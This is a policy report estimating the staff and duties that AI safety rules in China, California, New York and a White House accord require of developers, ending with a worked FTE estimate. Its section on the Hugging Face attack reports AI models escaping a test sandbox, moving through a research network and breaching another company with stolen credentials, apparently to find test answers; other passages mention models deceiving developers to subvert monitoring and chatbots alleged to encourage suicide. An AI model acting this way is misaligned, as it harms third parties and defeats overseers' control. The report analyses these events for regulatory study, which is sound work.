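- Annotators must receive safety training and pass an assessment before they start work. The training covers the law, the labelling rules, the software, and how to check labels for quality and safety. The company must retrain and reassess annotators periodically, and be able to suspend them.
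- Reviewers check the annotators' work. The same person may not label and review data within one task. At least one reviewer must approve every safety annotation, a label used to make the model's answers safer. For labels that teach the model other skills, the company can check a sample from each batch.
- Monitoring personnel follow national policy, analyse complaints and help improve the service's output. Their number must be "appropriate to the scale of the service".
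- An intellectual-property lead takes charge of the rules for using protected works as training data.

Each task requires at least two people because the annotator and the reviewer must be different, but they could swap roles on the next task. Neither has to be a full-time employee. The standard also allows software to label data, which could greatly reduce the number of annotators needed.

People who review safety labels are harder to replace with a model. The standard's suggested assessment method includes checking for a record that each safety label passed a manual review. If a developer used a model to produce 100,000 safety labels, people would still need to check all 100,000. The amount of human work therefore depends partly on how many safety labels the developer chooses to use.

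A companion standard on annotation, GB/T 45674, might limit that choice. Its 2024 draft required safety annotations to make up at least 30 percent of all annotations, according to Bit Wise in *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*. Under that draft, a developer with a million annotations would need people to review at least 300,000 of them. China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had not found a public copy of the full text by December 2025, so the 30 percent minimum may not be the current requirement.

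The suggested assessment also includes interviews with the intellectual-property lead and the monitoring personnel. The lead must understand how the company manages intellectual property, and the monitors must be able to do their jobs. This makes it harder for a company to meet the standard by naming an uninformed employee in a document, but the company could still give the duties to an existing lawyer or content manager.

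Other provisions require work without specifying a job role. Developers must regularly audit their code for security flaws and inspect the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behavior. They must also monitor users' input for attacks on the model. These tasks require security engineers, whose skills differ from those of the annotators and monitors.

### The recurring workload

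An appendix to the standard gives figures for the materials a company should maintain and the checks it should make. The table shows the main figures.

| Work | Minimum amount | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Library of keywords for finding prohibited content | 10,000 keywords | Update at least weekly |
| Questions that test whether the model's output is safe | 2,000 questions | Update at least monthly |
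| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | Update at least monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | Update at least monthly |
| Manual check of training data | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At each full assessment |
| Manual check of output | Answers to 1,000 questions | At each full assessment |
| Manual check of refusals | 300 questions from each of the two refusal banks | At each full assessment |

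A text-only service would need at least 5,600 manual checks for the last three rows. A service trained on text, images, audio and video would need at least 17,600, because the company must check 4,000 training items of each type. The company also tests larger samples of training data with software and checks other records, such as dataset licences and users' permission to train on their conversations.

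At least 96 percent of the training items checked by hand, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers, must be free of the listed problems. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by making the model refuse every sensitive subject. The company therefore needs someone to decide which answers to these questions are acceptable.

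The weekly and monthly updates can take little work, because the appendix doesn't say how many entries must change. One employee might add a few keywords each week, while a large company might search constantly for new slang that users have invented to avoid its filters. According to Bit Wise, the question banks are updated monthly to keep up with changing censorship directives. If so, the amount of work would depend on political events as well as the number of users.

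Model updates also create repeated work, because the standard requires a new in-house safety assessment after each important update. It doesn't define "important", so a developer that counts every new version might repeat thousands of manual checks several times a year, while one that uses a narrower definition could do far fewer.

### How far companies have to comply

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies are not legally required to follow. The workload figures have an even weaker status, because they are in an appendix labelled "for reference". The main text requires a company to check its data and output, but gives a bank of test questions only as an example of how to make a model safer.

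The filing procedure makes these figures more important than their legal status suggests. A company must submit its keywords, test questions and annotation rules with its application for a large model, and an official can compare them with the standard. A company with only 200 test questions would have to persuade the CAC that this was enough.

Bit Wise cites NetEase, a Chinese technology company, as saying that provincial regulators often demand higher scores than the standard requires. NetEase advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions, rather than the minimum of 2,000, and to show that their model refuses at least 97 percent of the questions it should, rather than the minimum of 95 percent. NetEase sells help with content compliance, so it gains if companies believe that approval is difficult. Its advice dates from the draft standard, but the final version kept both minimums.

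However, some sources question how well the rules can be enforced. In a note to its May 2026 translation of the final standard, CSET repeated its earlier doubts about how enforceable the stricter measures were. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on the origin of training data and on intellectual property were difficult to enforce. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could use prohibited data and hide it from regulators.

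These accounts are compatible because officials can observe some of the work more easily than the rest. They can question a chatbot to see whether it gives forbidden answers, but those answers don't show whether every annotator passed an assessment or every dataset had a valid licence. Companies therefore have a stronger reason to employ people who test and correct output than people who trace the origin of data.

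Companies probably do much of this work themselves. The draft standard allowed developers to hire an outside organisation to run the assessments, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost none had done so. According to Bit Wise, large technology companies probably have entire teams that control the content of services already in use.

### Companion services and ethics committees

In December 2025, the CAC published draft measures on AI services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users, such as those that imitate a friend or partner. The draft called for content-management staff suited to the service's size and types of users, and required a human to take over the conversation if a user clearly stated an intention to commit suicide or self-harm.

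The second requirement could be expensive for a small company. Users can be in danger at any hour, so the company would need trained people on call day and night, even if it rarely needed them. The final text could change either provision.

China's rules on ethics committees apply to a wider range of organisations. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued trial measures on ethics review, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), which cover universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies. An organisation that works on AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas, and must give the committee the staff, office space and funding it needs.

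The committee needs at least seven members, including people from outside the organisation, which makes this one of the few Chinese rules to set a number. This doesn't create seven new jobs, because professors, lawyers and engineers can serve alongside their normal work, and the support staff might be a single administrator. A company whose research doesn't involve a sensitive area can decide whether it needs a committee.

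Newer rules deal specifically with AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* required organisations that create AI algorithms, models and systems to set up an ethics review committee or use an outside one. CSET, which translated the draft, says the committees' task is to confirm that the technology does not endanger human life or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. The same reviewers might therefore consider both physical danger and political acceptability.

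The government released a final trial version in April 2026. If that version still allows developers to use an outside committee, a small developer could comply by paying for reviews, and the resulting jobs would be at the organisation that carries out the reviews.

### Staff for frontier risks

Chinese regulators based their national standard for generative AI services on a technical document from February 2024. In that document, they told developers to pay attention to the catastrophic risks of models that might deceive humans, copy or modify themselves, write malware, or help create biological or chemical weapons. According to Bit Wise, the document did not specify what developers should do about these risks, and the May 2024 draft of the standard omitted the passage.

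The final standard did not restore it. The 31 risks listed by the State Administration for Market Regulation do not specifically include weapons of mass destruction or loss of human control. A broad entry on endangering national security might cover some dangerous answers, but a company can complete the suggested tests without employing a biologist or anyone who studies whether models deceive their developers. The filing documents listed in the Guangzhou guide do not include a separate assessment of such risks either.

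A developer doesn't have to hire specialists in these risks to obtain a filing number, but it might still hire them because it expects the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 to become a standard.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments that are closer to a promise about staffing. They agreed to set up safety teams or organisational structures to manage risk, and to red-team their models. The commitments are voluntary and don't specify a number of staff. A company could also meet its commitment with an existing content-security team, unless it separately committed to work on risks from weapons or loss of control.

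The industry still seems to be working out how to organise this work. In January 2026, CAICT, a government-affiliated research institute, published a report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. It described defences against AI risks as still exploratory and safety testing as increasingly difficult, and said companies urgently needed a comprehensive framework for action.

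## Staff and duties required by US states

California's SB 53 covers the weapons and loss-of-control risks that China's filing procedure leaves out, but it specifies almost no staff positions. It requires the largest developers to write down how they handle catastrophic risk, follow those procedures, and report the worst incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties from 1 January 2027. Other state laws and a growing number of lawsuits concern chatbots that harm their users, and these create mostly content, clinical and legal work.

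### Duties under SB 53

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 computing operations includes those used for fine-tuning and other later changes, so a developer can cross it by training an older model further. The most demanding duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The table lists the main duties in AGORA's copy of the law and the work they create.

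| Duty | Who must do it | When | Work it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Review at least yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | Tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, security, drafting, internal checks |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | By the launch of a new or substantially modified model | Documentation, legal review |
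| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Assessment of models used inside the company, documentation |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Monitoring, investigation, legal judgement |
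| Run an anonymous channel for employees' warnings | Large frontier developers | Monthly updates to the person who reported; quarterly reports to officers and directors | Internal investigation, legal advice |

The framework probably creates most of the work. It must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model could be dangerous, what safeguards it applies, and how it protects unreleased model weights. SB 53 sets no standard for any of them, but a large developer that breaks its own published framework violates the law. A developer that commits to pathogen tests before every launch therefore needs someone to run them. It can reduce that work by revising the framework and publishing a justification, which is a weakness of enforcing rules that developers write themselves.

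The transparency report adds less. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

Most of the extra work is checking the text. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to ask evaluators for the evidence behind each claim, and to keep it. If the company redacts a document, it must explain why and keep the unredacted version for five years.

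Developers send their summaries of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. These summaries may require testing that a public launch would not, because a developer can use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. However, the law requires only a summary of "any assessment" the developer makes and lets it set the method in its own framework, so a company that does few tests would have little to summarise.

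SB 53's whistleblower rules protect many safety staff as "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for warning the authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This burden of proof gives the developer a reason to have a lawyer review decisions about safety staff.

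SB 53's whistleblower protections do not extend to contractors. An earlier version of the bill covered them, as well as outside organisations that help a developer manage catastrophic risk. If a developer moves its red-teaming from employees to a contractor, the people doing that work are not covered.

On its own, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation gives large developers little reason to hire people for any of this work.

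### The audit duty that California dropped

California twice considered making developers hire outside auditors. The first bill to propose this, SB 1047 in 2024, would also have allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train a model, rising to 30 percent for repeat offences. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a working group, whose report became the basis for SB 53.

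In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed bringing back the audit duty. Its analysis for a hearing on 16 July, *SB 53* (2025), proposed annual third-party audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. The committee would have started the audits in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

By 11 September, the bill no longer contained the duty. The committee's September analysis lists this among the changes that answered opponents' concerns, along with the cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of protection for contractors. Two industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

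The final version of SB 53 still mentions outside evaluators, but it only requires a developer to describe its approach to using them and report how involved they were. A developer could report that it rarely uses them. The law therefore does not guarantee demand for auditors, now or in 2030.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

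The amendments brought New York's law close to California's. The two laws use the same thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes their frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The wording differs slightly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. A developer could use one framework in both states if it wrote the document to meet New York's wording.

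The table shows the differences that matter most for staffing.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having facts to support a reasonable belief, that it occurred |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
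| Registration | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years |
| Fees for the regulator's costs | None | Large developers pay pro rata shares |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The shorter deadline could change how a company organises its staff. If engineers have good reason on a Friday evening to believe that a reportable incident has occurred, the company must report it by Monday evening. Someone has to be available over the weekend to investigate, and someone else to decide whether the facts meet the legal definition. With fifteen days, the same people could usually do this during normal working hours.

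RAISE comes closest to naming posts in its disclosure statement, which must identify a first, second and third contact. The first contact must receive the government's inquiries, which existing lawyers could do alongside their other work. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the new office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a developer that fails to file the statement or correct false information in it.

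The office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. The state budget includes $10.4 million for IT systems and a team to implement RAISE, according to Finance.ua (2026), a Ukrainian financial news site. DIGIT's first employee is Mark Gilman, formerly general counsel and head of compliance at the AI compliance company Theta Lake. The state has not said how many people DIGIT will eventually employ. If ten large developers shared the $10.4 million equally, each would pay about $1 million. That money would support safety jobs in the government, which would not appear in a count of developers' staff.

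DIGIT can also add reporting requirements through regulation, so the workload could grow without a new law. It already specifies quarterly deadlines for the summaries of internal use, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The same guide advises developers to involve their model safety, engineering, security and legal teams in the framework, along with designated managers. An established developer may already employ everyone it needs for this work.

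Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois together as a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting. One team can probably handle all three, because the same tests and investigations can support reports to several states, but lawyers have another set of definitions and deadlines to check for each additional law.

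### The Hugging Face attack

The first major test of SB 53's incident rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally block hacking. The models were in an isolated environment, connected only to a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached the internet, and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems, apparently to look for the answers to their test.

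Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing. KQED found that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. A reportable critical safety incident generally has to involve death, injury or the harm that defines a catastrophic risk, such as more than $1 billion in property damage.

The one exception to that rule is that a developer must also report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit this kind of deception. KQED says this exclusion expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. Whether OpenAI had to report the attack therefore depends partly on whether the models deceived it and how much danger this revealed. Answering those questions takes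 engineers who can reconstruct what a model did, as well as lawyers.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have made the decision easier because it counted any loss of control that damaged someone's "rights in money or property", with no minimum loss. The cost of the Hugging Face break-in might have been enough to qualify. The legislature later narrowed the definition, which reduced the number of incidents that developers need staff to report.

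California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September 2026, then sued on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that Bonta called the Hugging Face hack one of 80 known incidents. News accounts of the suit do not mention a claim for penalties under SB 53.

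Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers unlawful, the Associated Press reports in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Either could cost far more than $1 million. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on Bonta's allegations.

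The suit matters to developers' hiring decisions even before a judgment. OpenAI needs lawyers to defend it and technical staff to find records and explain what the models did. Other developers now have a reason to secure their test environments and check their public promises, since Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's safety assurances were deceptive.

New York is also preparing to enforce its laws more actively. Its Attorney General, Letitia James, announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026 and is recruiting lawyers for it, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). In September, James asked AI workers to report dangerous or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* advises companies to consider internal investigations before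 a complaint arrives and warns they may have to preserve documents. This would create legal work at companies that have not been accused of anything.

### Companion chatbots and self-harm

Newsom signed SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, two weeks after SB 53, and both took effect on 1 January 2026. Unlike SB 53, SB 243 has no computing or revenue threshold. It applies to operators of chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, so it can apply to a start-up that has never trained a model.

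As enacted in 2025, SB 243 has three main groups of duties:

- The operator must maintain and publish a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service.
- If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images.
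- From July 2027, the operator must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report gives the number of crisis referrals and describes the operator's protocols, and the operator must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts.

The first group creates work for engineers and content specialists, who build the detection system and test it with difficult conversations. For example, a filter that looked for the word "suicide" would flag a novelist asking for help with a suicide scene but miss a teenager in danger who wrote only that everyone would be better off without them.

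SB 243 requires evidence-based methods, which gives operators a reason to consult psychologists or psychiatrists about which statements indicate danger. The law does not require a company to employ a clinician, though, and a small operator might use a consultant for a few days. It also allows automatic referrals, so operators can avoid the round-the-clock staffing that China's draft rules on companion services would require.

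Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages of either $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. A thousand successful claims for the minimum amount would cost an operator $1 million in damages, the same as the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. A single death could lead to a much larger claim for actual losses. By contrast, members of the public cannot sue for the civil penalty under SB 53, and RAISE states that it creates no private right to sue.

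New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires operators to detect and respond to expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to tell users that they are not talking to a human, according to Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety*. The notice must appear at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. The law excludes systems that a business uses only for customer service, internal purposes or employee productivity. An updated version of the law takes effect in January 2027, and New York will ban unsafe chatbot features for children from June 2027. Operators that serve children there will probably need to know which users are minors, creating more work for engineers and privacy lawyers.

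### Lawsuits over chatbot harm

Much of the legal risk from chatbots comes from older consumer protection laws. In August 2025, before SB 243 was signed, California Attorney General Bonta and 44 other attorneys general wrote to 12 AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, after reports of sexually inappropriate conversations between chatbots and children. They told the companies that they had legal obligations to children as consumers, according to *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*, published by Bonta's office.

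The same month, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to kill himself. Bonta and Delaware's Attorney General, Kathleen Jennings, cited the case in a letter to OpenAI in September. They had unusual leverage because they were reviewing OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company and could have delayed or blocked it. But Bonta did not prescribe any safety measures or staff, telling The San Francisco Standard, "We leave it to them for the how" (*California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025).

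OpenAI announced parental controls two days before the letter and days after the parents sued. The lawsuit may have prompted the announcement, but the company was also in talks with the attorneys general that week and may have planned the controls earlier. In any case, people had to design the controls, decide which warnings parents should receive and deal with mistakes.

In June 2026, Florida announced what it called the first state-led suit against OpenAI and Altman. Its 83-page complaint alleged that ChatGPT had aided violent attacks, driven vulnerable people to suicide and addicted young users, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By mid-November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot. The allegations include that it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others, according to the Associated Press.

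Each case requires lawyers, as well as engineers to retrieve conversations and explain how earlier versions of the model worked. A company may also hire clinicians and content staff to prevent further cases. Many of these people would hold "safety" jobs, but few would work on catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them, because its definition covers only harm from a single incident.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

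Federal officials have tried several times to limit these state laws. Congress rejected a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them in July 2025, but a new proposal appeared in the annual defence bill that November. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general opposed it (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*). The Federal Communications Commission also asked whether state AI laws obstruct telecommunications services. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general replied that the agency has no authority over information services such as AI (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*).

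In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous rules. An executive order cannot override a state law the way an act of Congress can. Governor Hochul signed the final RAISE Act three months after the order, and New York was still preparing to enforce it in late November 2026.

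California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the state may let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard. New York has a similar provision but requires copies of the reports. If Congress adopted such a standard, developers would still need people to detect and investigate incidents, but they could avoid some of the legal work of reporting to several states.

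A developer that expects Congress to replace the state laws could pay a law firm to handle compliance for a year or two instead of hiring its own lawyers. Developers have less reason to delay hiring evaluators and security engineers, whose work would probably be useful under any of these laws.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has meanwhile obtained a promise on staffing that goes further than SB 53 or RAISE. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Its text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits":

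- internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal and external reviewers.

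The arrangement resembles the division of responsibilities in the EU's Code. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, signed the Accord. Microsoft signed the Code, but its chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The Accord set no dates, but the White House announced some after meeting the companies on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce a process for implementing internal controls by that date. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

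This timetable requires companies to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The auditors can start by learning how each company works, but during that month they may have no agreed minimum against which to judge its controls. The Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could both say they had hired an auditor even if one commissioned a long technical investigation and the other a brief document review.

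Companies might not have to hire anyone for the internal team either. The Accord says that a company will "empower" a team, which could mean giving existing employees more authority. The White House's December statement says "form", which suggests a new team. Neither document sets a minimum size or required qualifications, so a team announced on 31 December could consist entirely of people who already worked on safety.

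The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Breaking it could still have consequences under state law. If a company falsely told the public that an independent auditor had checked its controls, a state could argue that the statement was deceptive, and in California it might also violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring advises companies to make sure their public claims about AI match their documented practices. For the six signatories, that now includes being able to show who is on the internal team and what the auditor examined.

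## Estimating how many people the rules require

Many of the tasks in these rules come with an amount or a deadline that can be converted into staff time. The number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) a task requires is the number of people it needs, times the days it takes them, times how often it recurs in a year, divided by 220, the number of working days in one FTE.

This estimate is for a hypothetical developer that serves the EU, China and California. It has signed the EU's Code, runs a text-only chatbot in China, and earns enough to count as a large frontier developer in California. Some of the amounts below come from the rules, and the rest are illustrative assumptions that readers can replace with their own.

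### Evaluators in the EU

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) names four risks and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If the developer assigns four evaluators to each risk, one round of tests takes 4 × 4 × 20 = 320 person-days. The developer's most capable model generally needs an updated Model Report every six months. If each update involves one round of tests, the annual total is 640 person-days, or about 2.9 FTE.

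The number of people involved is likely to be higher than the number of full-time jobs required. A biologist can't do the work of a specialist in cyberattacks, so 16 people might each spend 40 days a year on the required tests and the rest of their time on research or product work. The company could truthfully report an evaluation team of 16, although the required tests amount to less than three full-time jobs.

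If outside evaluators repeated all the tests with teams of the same size, they would need another 2.9 FTE, none of it on the developer's payroll. The Code lets the developer rely on the evaluators' assurances that those teams are large enough.

### Why one seat takes five people

Incident reporting and security monitoring can require someone to be available at any hour. A year has 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours. An employee who works 220 eight-hour days covers 1,760 of them, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes 8,760 ÷ 1,760, or about five employees. Keeping two on duty takes about ten, even if most nights pass without an incident.

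None of the reporting deadlines strictly requires someone to be on duty around the clock. The shortest are two days in the EU and, in the most urgent cases, 24 hours in California. Five engineers with other jobs could each be on call one week in five, and the developer might not hire anyone. Security is a stronger reason for constant staffing, since an intruder who gets in at midnight could copy a model's weights before morning. The Code doesn't mention night shifts, but the example assumes that one person is always on duty, both to watch for security alerts and to take the first reports of incidents.

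### Samples and safety labels in China

China's national standard suggests at least 5,600 manual checks for each full assessment of a text-only service. At one minute each, these checks take about 93 hours, including about 67 for the 4,000 items of training data. Two full assessments a year would take 0.1 FTE. Long documents may need more than a minute, but even at five minutes per item, the checks would take only about 0.5 FTE. The sample size doesn't depend on how much data the developer used to train its model.

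The rule that a person must approve every safety label has no such ceiling. At one minute a label, a full-time reviewer could approve about 105,000 a year. If the developer uses 300,000 safety labels, the draft minimum for a million annotations, it needs 2.8 FTE to review them, and twice as many if it doubles the labels.

The number of monitors needed depends on how much people use the chatbot. If people hold 10 million conversations a day with it and an automatic filter passes one in 10,000 to a human monitor, the monitors have 1,000 conversations to read every day of the year. At two minutes each, this takes 6.9 FTE.

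### The total for one developer

The table adds the remaining posts. Its estimate for California assumes 40 days for the yearly review of the safety framework, 15 days for each of four transparency reports, 10 days for each quarterly summary of internal use, and three days a month for the whistleblower channel.

| Regime | Work | Illustrative assumption | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Model evaluations | Four evaluators for each of four risks, 20 days, twice a year | 2.9 |
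| EU | Model Reports | Two people for 30 days, twice a year | 0.5 |
| EU | Security alerts and first incident reports | One seat, day and night | 5.0 |
| EU | Incident investigations | One person | 1.0 |
| EU | Oversight | One risk executive and two internal auditors | 3.0 |
| EU | Technical documentation and copyright | One person | 1.0 |
| China | Manual checks of data and answers | 5,600 checks at one minute, twice a year | 0.1 |
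| China | Updates to keywords and test questions | Half a day a week, plus three days a month | 0.3 |
| China | Filing and contact with officials | One person | 1.0 |
| China | Review of safety labels | 300,000 labels at one minute | 2.8 |
| China | Monitoring of conversations | 1,000 a day at two minutes | 6.9 |
| California | Framework, reports and whistleblower channel | 176 days | 0.8 |
| All | Total | | About 25 |

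California's share looks small partly because the table counts the EU first. A developer covered by both regimes can use the same evaluators for both, so adding separate estimates for each law would count them twice. A developer that served only California would still need evaluators if it had promised tests in its own framework.

Some assumptions affect the estimates far more than others. The next table shows the effect of separately changing the number of evaluators per risk and the share of Chinese conversations that reach a monitor.

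| Changed assumption | FTE for that work | Total FTE |
|---|---|---|
| Two evaluators per risk | 1.5 | 24 |
| Eight evaluators per risk | 5.8 | 28 |
| One conversation in 100,000 reaches a monitor | 0.7 | 19 |
| One conversation in 1,000 reaches a monitor | 69 | 88 |

The comparison is a little unfair because the second assumption varies over a wider range. But doubling the evaluators adds only 2.9 FTE, while doubling the conversations that reach a monitor adds 6.9. The wide range is also realistic because the Chinese standard sets no fixed number of monitors, so the number needed depends on how good the filter is and how cautious the company wants to be.

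### Fixed duties and duties that grow with use

If the Chinese chatbot became ten times as popular, the developer would need about 69 FTE for monitoring, even if the law and the filter stayed the same. It would still need only one risk executive and the same size sample of training data, and its evaluators would still test the same four risks. These duties take about the same amount of work however many people use the chatbot, although they recur with each new flagship model.

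Other duties fall between these extremes. Copyright complaints probably rise with the number of users, as do cases in which a chatbot must refer someone to a crisis service. Serious incidents may rise too, but the paperwork rises more slowly because the Code lets a developer cover similar incidents in one report if they occur within the same reporting period. The number of safety labels depends on how the developer trains its model and has little to do with how many people use it.

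The fixed work burdens small companies most. With a thousandth of the conversations, the example developer would need almost no monitors but still about 18 FTE for everything else, unless it qualified for simpler rules. For a large company, the fixed work is a small expense and monitoring can require most of the staff, so a big rise in its "safety" staff may only reflect growth in the number of people using its chatbot.

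### Where "17 percent" and "€400,000" come from

Two much-quoted figures suggest far higher costs than this, but neither is an estimate for general-purpose models. One is that complying with the AI Act adds 17 percent to the cost of an AI system, and the other is that it costs a company up to €400,000. Both go back to a study of the Act's first draft and concern high-risk systems, the Act's term for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure.

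In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the yearly cost of meeting five requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping, for a hypothetical system that cost €170,000 to develop. Their estimate was €29,277, or 17.2 percent of the development cost. It covered 343 hours of staff time at €32 an hour, plus a fifth of an additional employee, €5,000 of security testing and €500 of data. The hours and the additional employee together come to roughly 0.4 FTE, which is part of one person's job on a small project. Experts at the study's workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists, so the true cost could be higher.

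The percentage makes little sense for a frontier model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that OpenAI had to invest about €457 million to develop GPT-4. Seventeen percent of that is €78 million, enough to employ nearly 400 people at €200,000 each. A frontier model may cost 2,700 times as much, but nothing in the five requirements suggests that record-keeping grows in proportion to cost.

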